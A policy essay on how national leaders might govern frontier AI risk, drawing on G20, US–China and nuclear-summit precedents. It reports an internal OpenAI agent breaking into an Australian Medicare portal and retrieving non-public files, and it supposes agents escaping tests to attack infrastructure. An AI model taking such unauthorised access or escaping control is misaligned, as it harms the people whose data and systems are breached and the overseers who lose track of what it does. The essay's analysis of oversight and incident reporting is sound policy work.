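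Macron's defence is reasonable for France, where the Commission can already enforce some of the same duties under the AI Act. It does not help much in Canada or Norway, whose governments would need their own laws. CeSIA seems right about the text, but Macron may still turn out to be right about what it will lead to. He could have made that easier to judge by naming the month the repository would open.

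### Britain's plan for the G20

Burnham has at least set a deadline, as he wants G20 leaders to agree on the "Manchester Compact" at their summit on 27 and 28 November 2027. ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026) reported that he told the UN in September 2026 he would make AI central to Britain's G20 presidency. He also recalled that after the 2008 financial crisis, the G20 had used small working groups to agree on principles that each country then carried out.

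The compact would have four guardrails. People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in; developers should disclose risks and report incidents; independent experts should check how developers manage those risks; and AI should benefit the public. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* reports that the AI Security Institute is to publish proposed technical standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The standards would be a better early sign than any speech because engineers could check whether a model meets them.

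The timetable is slow for a danger that Burnham calls urgent. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reported that he accepted the world could not wait for the 2027 summit. The institute wrote to him that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. Long before November 2027, he could ask Parliament to give the institute a legal right to examine models, and he would not need any other country's consent.

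The G20's record on AI shows more agreement than enforcement. *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race* (Turobov, 2025) analysed 71 G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 and found that the passages on AI never used the language of competition or rivalry. However, the G20's 2019 AI principles are non-binding, and diplomats can easily keep rivalry out of a text that imposes no obligations. Members may also stay away, as the United States did from the 2025 summit in Johannesburg, whose declaration it did not join (Atlantic Council, *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*).

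### What leaders caused

Sunak's part in creating the British institute is unusually clear. He chose to fund it, gave its chair direct access to himself, and met the people who seem to have changed its purpose. Another prime minister might have set up something similar after ChatGPT became famous, but probably later and with less money, since no other government has spent as much.

The prime minister's influence on other countries is harder to separate from that of his officials. Australia took part in the Bletchley summit in 2023 but did not open its own AI security centre until 2026, the year after Jade Leung, the British institute's chief technology officer, visited to meet government leaders. Olivia Shen, who helped to organise the visit, called the institute a template for others, according to The Star. Leung seems to have done much of the persuading, although the prime minister made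 the institute possible.

The summits had less influence on the laws. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than two years before the Bletchley summit, and members of the European Parliament and national governments were already negotiating rules for general-purpose models when the summit began. In South Korea, the National Assembly passed its AI law on 26 December 2024, twelve days after impeaching President Yoon Suk Yeol, who had hosted the Seoul summit. His hosting may have helped put AI on the agenda, but legislators were evidently able to pass the law without him.

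Britain's decisions in 2026 have too many possible causes to sort out. According to The Week, Tom Ough of UnHerd wrote that it had taken the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions and the institute's letter to get Burnham "truly exercised" about AI. That could explain the Cabinet committee, which he announced about a week after the attack, but not the £120 million for the institute, which was in the Budget on 28 October, almost a month earlier. By the time of the Budget, Burnham had made his promise at the UN and the public knew about Hugging Face. On 22 October, governments and companies had also shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that much of the web depends on. Those events might have persuaded a finance minister to fund the institute without any encouragement from the prime minister.

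## Can leaders take responsibility without the United States and China?

Nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, a principle philosophers call "ought implies can". It seems to excuse most of the leaders who signed the September 2026 call, because their countries have no leading frontier developer. Jonas Gahr Støre, the Norwegian prime minister, cannot order a Californian company to switch off a model, so it would be unfair to blame him if the model kept running.

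Lacking the power to act is only a limited excuse, though. A tenant who has gambled away the rent cannot pay it, but the landlord can still blame him for gambling. Likewise, a prime minister who lacks a power may be to blame if he never asked parliament for it. And someone who can't prevent a danger can often detect it sooner or limit the damage. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister of Australia, faced all of these issues in September 2026, when he learned that an American company's AI agent had broken into an Australian government website three months earlier.

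### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in the United States), an OpenAI agent broke into a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then retrieved both public and non-public files from the Medicare portal.

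Albanese knew nothing about this and had no authority over OpenAI's internal tests, but he did have authority over the portal. OpenAI later explained that the agent had made the server carry out instructions through its public reporting page, without an account or password. That is a weakness in a government system. In June 2024 auditors had already rated the arrangements for managing cyber incidents at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, only "partly effective", according to GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024). The national audit office, ANAO, recorded that the agency agreed to ten recommendations. The auditors were mainly worried about how the agency would recover from a serious attack, so their report doesn't show that better management would have kept the agent out.

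OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI told nobody in Australia for another four weeks. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a repost of an Australian news story, says the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met Sam Altman in early September, about a week before the government was formally told. Altman may not have known about the portal then. Even if he did, Albanese could not have ordered him to mention it, because Australia had no mandatory reporting of AI incidents.

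OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42am on 10 September, in an inbox for public reports of security weaknesses. Staff found it a day and a half later during a daily check and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. They told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, the same day, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and the country's AI Safety Institute did not hear until the weekend, nine days after the email.

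The message to Albanese's office came 92 days after the break-in. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the break-in and at least 29 more to send an email. Australian agencies took the last nine, and Parliament can fairly question Albanese about those. Some checking was sensible, since a public inbox probably gets many false alarms. But four of the nine days came after staff had confirmed the weakness, which would have been far too long if the agent had been deleting patient records.

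Once he knew about the breach, Albanese used most of the powers he had. He complained to Altman by phone, made the breach public in New York on 23 September and set up a taskforce. Officials closed the portal and moved its data to more secure systems, according to National Herald's *Albanese raises concerns with OpenAI over Australian health data access*. They had learned what the agent did only when OpenAI gave them a technical briefing the day before.

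Altman declined to appear at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October and sent Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, instead (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). Kwon apologised and called the company's response to the breach "not good enough". When asked why nobody had contacted a minister, he said staff had thought of the breach as "a technical situation" (KBC, *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*). He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered it without OpenAI's email (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*).

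The committee could question Kwon but had little power to penalise him. The federal police said they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation. HeadTopics' article says the agent broke no current law, but no investigation has tested that claim. Still, the company's behaviour changed. Kwon said OpenAI now monitored models in real time during training and had told the government of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours. Bad publicity was probably much of the reason, since Australia had not passed a new law.

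Albanese's own accountability is incomplete. On 10 November his government accepted all 18 recommendations of a "rapid review" but did not publish the findings, and he suggested that national security was the reason. His department ran the review with several agencies, including Services Australia, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Services Australia, which had missed an email for a day and a half, was therefore helping to judge the response to it. The detailed timeline became public two weeks later because Senator Fatima Payman had asked for the documents.

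The lack of a reporting law was also partly the government's choice. In April 2026 the Australian Government (2026) still said that established laws would "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks. Albanese changed course in July and promised national AI standards, a month after the breach but before he knew about it.

### Washington's position

The American government has the most power over OpenAI. At the UN, the day before Albanese made the breach public, Donald Trump rejected a "globalist scheme" to control AI and said, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in." He added that his government would watch the technology closely, according to *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026), a Xinhua report in Global Times.

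Trump's main reason is competition with China. "Whoever wins with AI wins," he told reporters (ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026)). After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)). His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, argues more defensively that an American lead is the best protection against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

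Bessent has a point about misuse, because a country under attack wants better tools than its attacker. But a lead over China does not stop an American model from misbehaving in its own developer's tests. Companies that skip precautions to keep the lead could make such accidents more likely.

Trump has taken some responsibility for frontier AI. In June 2026 his administration stopped foreigners from using Anthropic's most advanced models. On 29 September he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump described it as "morally binding".

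These measures are consistent with his speech at the UN. A leader can accept a duty to protect his own country while refusing to write rules with anyone else, just as a government can inspect its food factories strictly without joining an international food agency.

But the people at risk don't all live in the United States. The June restriction treated foreigners as a source of danger, while in the Medicare case the danger came from the United States. A voluntary accord also gives Albanese nothing to enforce. Because Trump insists on having sole charge of American developers, he arguably owes other governments more, including at least a prompt warning when an American agent gets into their systems. He could promise that without joining any "globalist scheme", since he has offered something similar to China.

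### Beijing's position

Xi's language is much closer to that of the leaders who want joint controls. At the White House on 24 September, he said the two countries had "the capability and responsibility" to keep AI "always under human control". The Korea Times' *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump* (2026) reports that he also urged them to draw on their respective strengths instead of guarding against each other, and to work together against misuse.

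That second request would suit China very well. The United States restricts the chips that Chinese companies can buy, and would presumably allow more sales if it stopped guarding against China. In November, when asked about an American-led agreement on AI supply chains, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said China opposed "closed, exclusive groupings" in AI, as VOA (2026) paraphrased her. Xi may well fear losing control of AI too, in which case his government's fears and commercial interests would coincide.

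Xi's words are useful to other leaders, but they commit China to little. China has joined neither the September 2026 call nor the Paris Call. It would be more impressive if Beijing let foreign institutes test its companies' strongest models before release, as Anthropic let the British institute test Mythos.

### What the two have agreed

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. In Washington they agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI and, separately, a communication channel for incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House's promise, in its fact sheet, of a further exchange by November.

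The channel is meant to stop an accident from becoming a security crisis. If an agent escaped from an American company's tests and broke into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing would see an attack coming from American computers and might assume that the American government had ordered it. A quick message with technical evidence could keep them from retaliating. For that to work, both sides have to agree in advance which incidents require a message, who sends it and how much it reveals. The White House announcement settled none of this and gave no starting date, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

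In mid-November the emergency mechanism was still not operating, VOA reported, citing Reuters. The two governments relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials. That may be enough when the officials know what has happened. But if Bessent hasn't been told about an incident, he can't warn his Chinese counterpart, He Lifeng, and news of the Medicare breach took 92 days to reach a prime minister's office.

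The week of the Shenzhen meeting began badly. On 15 November the State Department announced the San Francisco Declaration, in which the United States and nine partners agreed to protect their AI supply chains. The next day the Commerce Department tightened the limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in overseas data centres.

Trump and Xi met on 19 November anyway. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to set up "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without going into exactly what it is. The brief report doesn't describe the guardrails, so it would be unwise to conclude much from them.

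Bessent was more specific in a television interview the next day, but not consistent. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" an AI system makes. He then said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that "no major military operation" should begin without a human. The first version would prevent a drone from choosing even a single target alone, while the other two might allow it if the strike was small enough. He also did not say what counts as involvement, which could mean anything from planning the operation to pressing a button when the computer recommends it.

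Even the weakest version would cover military AI, which the leaders' declarations leave out. But it would not restrain a company training a model, and Bessent insisted that it had nothing to do with competition.

Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, thinks that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe, but that their desire to win makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". The record so far supports her, as the two governments have agreed to little beyond talks and have kept competing during them.

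Trump and Xi are next due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, but other leaders may gain little from the summit. In July, Patrick (2026) reported in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* that, according to his sources, the Americans had hollowed out the G20's agenda.

### What other leaders can do alone

A reporting law is the most obvious answer to the Medicare case. The Australian review recommended only that the government "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting. Ministers have since gone further and plan a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify the government "rapidly" or for refusing independent checks of their models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The proposed duties would apply throughout a model's development as well as after release (UA.News' *Australia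 to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*), which matters because the agent in the portal was internal. The bill is due in parliament in 2027.

If such a law had given OpenAI 72 hours to report the breach after recording it, Services Australia would have known 26 days sooner, by 15 August instead of 10 September. The law would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the breach.

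Sceptics could go further and argue that starting the reporting deadline at discovery rewards companies for not looking. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day searching old records for misbehaviour, and a less careful competitor could save the money and have nothing to report. The review's proposed "failure to prevent" offence might help. It would make a company criminally liable if its model caused harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent, and a court could treat a refusal to monitor as unreasonable. Companies that report on time are also expected to get some protection from penalties.

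An Australian fine has little effect if a foreign company can ignore it, so these laws depend on market access. The European Commission can already restrict a model's availability in the EU or withdraw it from the market. Australia's market is much smaller, but companies may still be reluctant to leave it. In October 2025, during a dispute over copyright, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the company would be in Australia whichever approach the country chose (Večernji list's *OpenAI odbio popustiti Australiji u sporu o autorskim pravima*).

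Building a policy on a lobbyist's remark would be rash. A company could stay in Australia and still release its best models there a year late, which would hurt Australian hospitals and businesses. Washington might treat the penalties as a trade barrier. It could also cut off access to American models, as it did in June, so a country that depends on them has less leverage than its number of customers suggests. And the threat would not deter a developer that gives its model away and sells nothing in Australia.

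Testing has a similar limit. Australia's AI Safety Institute is supposed to assess models independently, but Prins Ralston, who runs the professional body for Australian technology workers, questioned whether the plan provides the staff for this, asking, "Where are those people in the plan?" Even a well-staffed institute that tested products before release would not have seen the Medicare agent, because OpenAI had not released it.

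The Australian government hopes to persuade companies to train models in Australia, which it thinks would give it "access and influence". It would gain some of both, since inspectors can enter a data centre in Sydney and a court can order its owner to turn off the computers. But a government that has worked hard to attract a data centre will hesitate to close it, and the dangers of training would then be in Australia too.

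Governments are also customers, and can put conditions in their contracts without a new law. A health ministry could require any AI company it pays to report incidents to a named official within two days, including incidents involving models the ministry doesn't use. This works only if the ministry can do without the company's products. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reported that the Australian government has told its agencies they "do not need access to the most advanced frontier AI models to stay protected" and should fix long-neglected basics first.

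The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, sounded more concerned in November, when he said that the time between detecting a weakness and exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours. He said the government must use AI to find weaknesses before others do. If he is right, agencies may soon need the best models available, and the companies that sell them could use that need as leverage.

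A prime minister can prepare his own agencies for AI risks without foreign cooperation. Official Australian guidance, *Defending against AI enabled cyber attacks*, tells organisations to appoint a named executive who is accountable for the risk from attackers using AI and from the organisation's own use of it. It also advises boards to accept that websites will sometimes go offline briefly for urgent repairs. Albanese could require every agency to follow this advice and to pass any report from an AI developer to the national cyber coordinator within hours. These steps would not address the causes of the danger, but his office would have found out about a week earlier if staff had passed on OpenAI's email as soon as they read it.

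### What they could do together

Some countries without a leading frontier developer have a strong position further up the supply chain. The Netherlands, which signed the Paris Call, is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips. Japan and South Korea supply other essential parts. In theory these governments could allow sales only to buyers who met agreed safety standards.

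In practice, the supply chain is already an American project. Japan, South Korea, Britain and Australia all signed the San Francisco Declaration, which aims in part to prevent the theft and smuggling of sensitive technology and to resist economic coercion. Washington would probably see any use of the same supply chain to pressure American developers as coercion. Such pressure would also be a slow and clumsy way to deal with a dangerous model, because a developer can keep training on chips it already owns.

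The most ambitious proposal is a new institution. Støre compared the body he and Alexander Stubb of Finland propose to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews. It would convene governments when AI reaches capability thresholds, set standards, and help verify that countries and companies follow them. António Guterres wants something similar, a risk management framework "backed by independent oversight".

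The absence of the United States and China weakens verification most. Inspectors need permission to enter the places where companies train models, and most of the leading sites are in those two countries. An institution without them could write excellent standards but might be unable to check whether those sites met them. Some of its supporters also have mixed motives. Emmanuel Macron told the UN that every region should have its own computing power and large language models, and that France intended to take part in the race for frontier AI. Having its own frontier developer would give France more control over the danger, but it would also add a competitor to the race.

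A smaller institution could still do useful work on incidents. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about misbehaving agents. A developer could send a single report to a shared office, whose staff would work out which countries were exposed and phone someone in each. Members could make the report a condition of selling in any of their markets, which would be a much stronger threat than Australia can make alone. American companies might not object much, since Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI would welcome mandatory reporting. If such an office had existed in the summer of 2026, a report in August could have led a dozen governments to check their portals before OpenAI's email reached Canberra.

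## What happened when leaders took responsibility for other risks?

The leaders who signed the Paris Call set no deadlines for their promises, but Barack Obama set one when he took up nuclear terrorism. In a speech in Prague in April 2009, he called on the world to secure all vulnerable nuclear material within four years. A year later, he invited other leaders to Washington to say what each would do toward that goal.

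### How the nuclear pledges worked

In *The Nuclear Security Summits* (Kutchesfahani, Davenport and Connolly, 2018), Laura Holgate, who prepared the summits for Obama, explains why the leaders concentrated on nuclear material. A terrorist group can find a crude bomb design in public sources, but it cannot make highly enriched uranium or plutonium, because that takes a large and expensive industry. Keeping terrorists from getting the material is therefore the most effective protection. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2016) put the world's stock at roughly 2,000 tonnes, and some of it was in civilian research reactors with poor security.

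Leaders from 53 countries took part in the nuclear security summits, held in Washington in 2010, Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington again in 2016. Like other summits, these produced communiqués that everyone had to agree on. They also introduced the "house gift", a specific step that a leader promised on behalf of one country, so no other country could weaken it. Ukraine, for example, promised in 2010 to give up all its highly enriched uranium, enough for four bombs. It shipped out the last of it in 2012, two years before Russia seized Crimea.

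From 2012, groups of countries also made joint pledges, called gift baskets, on subjects such as smuggling. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Security Summit at a Glance* counts 13 in Seoul, 14 in The Hague and 21 at the last summit.

No pledge was legally binding. Governments even rejected a standard form for reporting their progress, according to *The Nuclear Security Summit* (Cann, Davenport and Parker, 2016). More than 90% of participants still sent in reports in 2012 and 2014. Leaders who had made promises in front of fifty others would see most of them again in two years, and few wanted to arrive with nothing to announce.

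Estimates of the share of pledges that governments kept vary. In *The Nuclear Security Summit*, Cann, Davenport and Balza (2012) counted 67 pledges from the first summit and judged about 80% of them complete shortly before the second. In a 2016 count, Cann and colleagues listed only 60 pledges from that summit and judged more than 90% complete by the second. The White House claimed that governments made over 260 pledges across the first three summits and kept more than three-quarters of them. These are good results for voluntary promises, but high completion rates were easier to reach because organisers had encouraged leaders to bring steps their countries had "recently completed" as well as new ones.

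Estimates of the material removed also differ. Cann and colleagues put the total at more than 1,500 kilograms, and the UK government (2016) puts it at almost 3,000 kilograms from 27 countries. Even the higher figure is only 0.15% of 2,000 tonnes. But that percentage understates what the summits achieved, because a thief needs only one badly guarded store, and the summits emptied many. The number of countries with weapons-usable material fell from 32 in 2010 to 24 at the end of 2015 and 22 by 2018.

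Some of this would have happened without the summits. Several governments had planned for years to send uranium back to the countries that supplied it, and the summits sped this up. The effect on treaties is easier to see. Few countries had ratified a 2005 amendment that extended an international convention to nuclear material in storage and use. The number of ratifications rose fivefold between 2009 and 2016, and the amendment came into force a month after the last summit.

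The summits' largest gap was that they hardly dealt with military programmes, which held about 83% of the world's weapons-usable material. The *2016 Nuclear Security Summit Progress Report* (2016), from the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes NTI's proposal for a joint statement in which countries would affirm that military material needs protection and describe their own measures. Several countries refused to sign even that. The AI declarations also leave out military uses, so leaders have again excluded the systems they control most directly.

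### After the last nuclear summit

The leaders agreed that the 2016 summit would be their last, partly because they were tired of the meetings. They left a contact group of officials and action plans for five international bodies. Less than two years later, Holgate wrote that momentum had "certainly slowed" and that working-level officials "often seem to have forgotten about the pledges their leaders made".

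NTI scores countries on how well they protect nuclear material. *The 2020 NTI Nuclear Security Index* (Holgate, 2020) reported that progress had slowed significantly since 2018, and linked this to the end of the nuclear security summits. Holgate had helped to run the summits before joining NTI, so she may have been inclined to think they mattered. The timing also doesn't fit this explanation perfectly, since NTI had noticed a slowdown before the last summit, and scores kept improving for two years after it. But governments were probably still carrying out old pledges in those two years.

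NTI (2023) then recorded a decline in nuclear security for the first time. In NTI's *What the data shows* (2026), the American score falls by 10 points, the largest drop for any country between two editions, and Russia's falls by seven. Russia has also produced 4,000 kilograms of new weapons-usable material since 2023, more than the highest estimate of what the summits removed. Another summit is unlikely to have prevented this, because Russia had stayed away from the one in 2016 and its full-scale invasion of Ukraine ended much of the cooperation that remained.

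The steps that were hard to reverse lasted best. The number of countries with weapons-usable material is still 22, and Ukraine has none for an invading army to capture. Promises to keep doing something, such as guarding a site well or inviting inspectors, needed attention that leaders no longer gave. NTI does see new leadership from a group of 12 countries. Five of them, Britain, Canada, Finland, Japan and the Netherlands, are among the nine on the Dutch government's list of Paris Call signatories.

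### Why bankers needed presidents

The G20's finance ministers and central bank governors had been meeting for almost a decade when the American bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008. Paul Martin, a former Canadian prime minister, had long wanted a G20 for leaders and had pressed George W. Bush to call one in 2005, according to the G20 Research Group (2008). Bush finally called one in November 2008, when the crisis was out of control.

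Ministers were not enough for two reasons. First, the development magazine D+C points out that financial authorities have a limited jurisdiction, whereas leaders can put anything on their agenda. A finance minister could discuss bank capital, but rescuing the world economy also involved trade, public spending and the balance of power in international institutions. Second, the G7 did not include the leaders of China, India and Brazil. Martin (2008), in *The Challenge for the First L20 Summit*, wanted to end meetings at which rising powers were "invited for lunch and then dismissed".

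At their London summit in April 2009, G20 leaders announced a $1.1 trillion programme. GlobalCapital, a financial news service, describes $1 trillion of it as money for the International Monetary Fund, but the total in the leaders' communiqué also included trade finance and loans from development banks. The leaders also turned a small forum of financial officials into the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together finance ministries, central banks, regulators and the bodies that write international standards. The FSB recommends rules, monitors who has adopted them and reports to the G20, but it cannot compel anyone to adopt them.

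Bank regulation needed common rules for much the same reason as AI testing does. If one country makes its banks hold more capital to absorb losses, business may move to a country that doesn't. In Pittsburgh in September 2009, the G20 leaders promised to raise capital standards together.

The FSB's *G20 Implementation Monitoring Review* (2025) reports that the leaders' reform of derivatives is largely complete. Derivatives are contracts such as insurance against a borrower's default. Before 2008, banks traded most of them privately, so nobody knew who owed what to whom. The leaders wanted standard contracts to go through central clearing houses by the end of 2012. Many countries were late, but nearly all the large markets have now made this change.

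Basel III, the package of stricter rules on bank capital, has gone more slowly. Regulators published the first part in 2010. They published the last in 2017 and set a deadline of January 2023 for it. By late 2025 Britain had postponed the last part to 2027 and the United States had set no date, although it had hosted two of the first three leaders' summits. The FSB expects full adoption to take nearly 20 years from the start of Basel III. But in March 2026 the Basel Committee's *Governors and Heads of Supervision welcome progress to implement Basel III* (2026) reported that about 75% of its member jurisdictions had adopted the outstanding standards or would soon.

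The leaders also wanted to be able to let a huge bank fail without using public money. Regulators now list 29 or 30 such banks each year and require them to have extra funds to absorb losses. Credit Suisse was on the list when it ran into trouble in March 2023, and the Swiss government still had to arrange a takeover with a public backstop. According to The Standard's *Global watchdog urges authorities to close gaps in emergency funding*, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) has since found that fewer than half of jurisdictions could fund a failing bank quickly and on a large enough scale. The FSB thinks the new capital rules kept the 2023 turmoil from becoming a worse crisis. This seems likely, though the FSB is judging its own programme.

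Governments have generally carried out the reforms agreed soon after the crisis better than the later ones. The FSB suggests this is because fear was still fresh at first and the pandemic later distracted regulators. A follow-up review in October 2026 attributed delays mostly to differences in national laws, markets and political capacity, according to Portfolio's *Figyelmeztetést adtak ki a mesterséges intelligenciáról* (2026). Gordon Smith, a Canadian quoted by GlobalCapital, thought early on that the G20 had shown it could manage a crisis but not that it could coordinate permanently.

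Still, the leaders had created a body, the FSB, that could deal with a danger they had not thought of, without anyone having to call a summit first. Mondaq's *Financial Regulation Weekly Bulletin* (2026) reported that the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, wrote to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors in August 2026 about frontier AI, especially cyberattacks. The FSB has also advised financial firms, in non-binding guidance, to define when an AI agent has to ask a human for approval.

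### The health council that leaders did not build

Before 2020, health ministers were in charge of preparing for pandemics, but they rarely controlled the budget, the borders or the schools. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency over Covid-19 on 30 January 2020. Many governments then waited to see what would happen, and the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response later called February a lost month.

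The panel published its report, *COVID-19: Make it the Last Pandemic*, in May 2021, when more than three million people had died. Its chairs were Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia, and Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand who signed The Elders' appeal on AI five years later. The panel proposed a Global Health Threats Council led by heads of state and government. The council would keep leaders interested between pandemics, check whether countries were meeting their targets, and guide spending from a new fund of $5 billion to $10 billion a year.

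The panel wanted a council of leaders mainly because governments had not acted on earlier warnings. Commissions set up after Ebola and swine flu had recommended many of the same preparations. A health minister who asks for money to prevent something that may not happen for 20 years will usually lose to a minister with a hospital to open, so the panel wanted to involve someone who could overrule both.

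Leaders did not create the council, even in their declaration on pandemic preparedness at the United Nations in September 2023. Governments gave no joint explanation, so the reasons are partly guesswork. Many wanted to keep the subject within the WHO, where every member has a vote, and disliked having a select group above it. There were also competing proposals. In July 2021 a G20 panel on finance proposed a board of health and finance ministers, and in 2022 the WHO's director-general proposed a leaders' council tied to the WHO. By 2023 most leaders were also thinking about inflation and the war in Ukraine.

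Parts of the plan went ahead at a lower level. The G20 set up a joint task force of finance and health officials in 2021, and the World Bank opened a Pandemic Fund in 2022. The fund initially raised about $2 billion, well short of the panel's annual figure. WHO members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025 without the United States. They had yet to negotiate an important part of it, on sharing virus samples and the resulting vaccines.

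The panel's pandemic proposal is the closest of these cases to the AI institution that Norway and Finland want. It came after a disaster that every leader had lived through, whereas supporters of the AI proposal have only had warnings. They may have an easier time in one respect, because AI has no equivalent of the WHO and so there is less to protect. But delay hurt the panel's proposal, as it hurt bank reform. The panel reported in May 2021, and leaders took more than two years to discuss it.

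### Answering for a government's own systems

In the nuclear and banking cases, leaders took charge of a danger before or during a crisis. Two other leaders had to answer for their governments' automated decisions after those decisions had harmed people.

Parents in the Netherlands receive a childcare benefit in advance and pay part of the cost themselves. For years, if a parent had missed a signature or failed to pay a few hundred euros of their share, the tax office could demand the whole year's benefit back, which often came to tens of thousands of euros. It labelled many parents fraudsters and refused to let them repay in affordable instalments. From 2013 a self-learning model also gave applications a risk score, based partly on whether the applicant was Dutch. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how officials examined the applications with the highest scores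 without knowing why they had scored so high.

Officials used the model to select people for checks, and the harsh rules then caused most of the harm. Mark Rutte's government resigned on 15 January 2021, a month after a parliamentary inquiry called the affair an unprecedented injustice. At the time, about 26,000 parents were thought to be affected, but officials have since recognised more than 40,000 as victims. Each is entitled to at least €30,000, though many have waited years for a full settlement. The political penalty was smaller than it looked, because an election was due in March anyway, Rutte's party won it, and he remained prime minister until 2024.

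Australia's Robodebt scheme took a person's annual income from the tax office, divided it by 26 and treated the result as the person's income for every fortnight. Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job, claims benefits and truthfully reports no income. Her annual income is A$26,000, so the system counts her as earning A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits and sends her a debt notice. She then has to prove the notice wrong, perhaps with payslips from years ago.

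Between 2015 and 2019, the government unlawfully claimed about A$1.7 billion from some 433,000 people this way. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging would probably require a change in the law. In July 2023, a royal commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". She found that Scott Morrison, who took the scheme to Cabinet as a minister and later became prime minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled, which he denied. Voters had already removed his government. The state repaid the money it had collected and added A$112 million in a settlement, less than A$300 a person on average. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

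These systems were far less capable than frontier AI and the governments had complete control over them, yet no one at the top stopped them early. The pressure to stop them came mostly from campaigners, lawyers, journalists and a few persistent members of parliament, including Pieter Omtzigt, whose party was in Rutte's coalition. Each victim tended to assume the mistake was their own. A government that lets an AI agent decide benefit claims could repeat these failures, and its leader could hardly blame the developer for a rule the government had written.

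Leaders had also paid attention to the subject beforehand, but they focused on the wrong part of it. Rutte chaired a ministerial committee on fighting fraud from 2013, and Australia's 2015 budget included expected savings of more than A$1 billion. Both governments vigorously pursued a risk they could measure in money.

### When a leader's promise works

The table compares the cases on four features that seem to decide whether a leader's promise has any effect.

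| Case | Countable target | Deadline | Body to carry on | Control over the thing promised | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear summits | Yes: kilograms, sites, countries | Four years, then the next summit | Weak: a contact group and action plans | Strong for a country's own civil material | Material removed; attention faded after 2016 |
| G20 bank reform | Mostly: rules adopted, contracts cleared | Yes, but often missed | Strong: the FSB | Strong, because banks need licences | Early reforms mostly done; later ones slow |
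| Health threats council | Planned | No firm date | The council itself | Partial | Not built |
| Dutch and Australian action on fraud | Yes: money recovered | Yearly budgets | Existing agencies | Complete | Money collected, often unjustly |

The last row is a reason for caution about the other three, because it shows that the four features help leaders keep bad promises as well as good ones. Counting worked well for uranium because each kilogram removed was itself part of the danger. Money recovered from parents was a poor measure of fraud because the total also rose whenever the tax office made a false accusation.

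For AI, too, the things that are easy to count are often poor measures. Anyone could check whether a company had published the safety framework it promised in Seoul, but SaferAI's low scores suggest that a published framework could still be poor. Better targets exist for parts of the problem. A government could measure the hours between an incident's discovery and the warning to its victim, or count how many of its agencies can run for a week without their computers. Inspectors could count the developers whose shutdown mechanisms they had tested themselves. But nobody has a comparable measure of how likely a future model is to escape human control.

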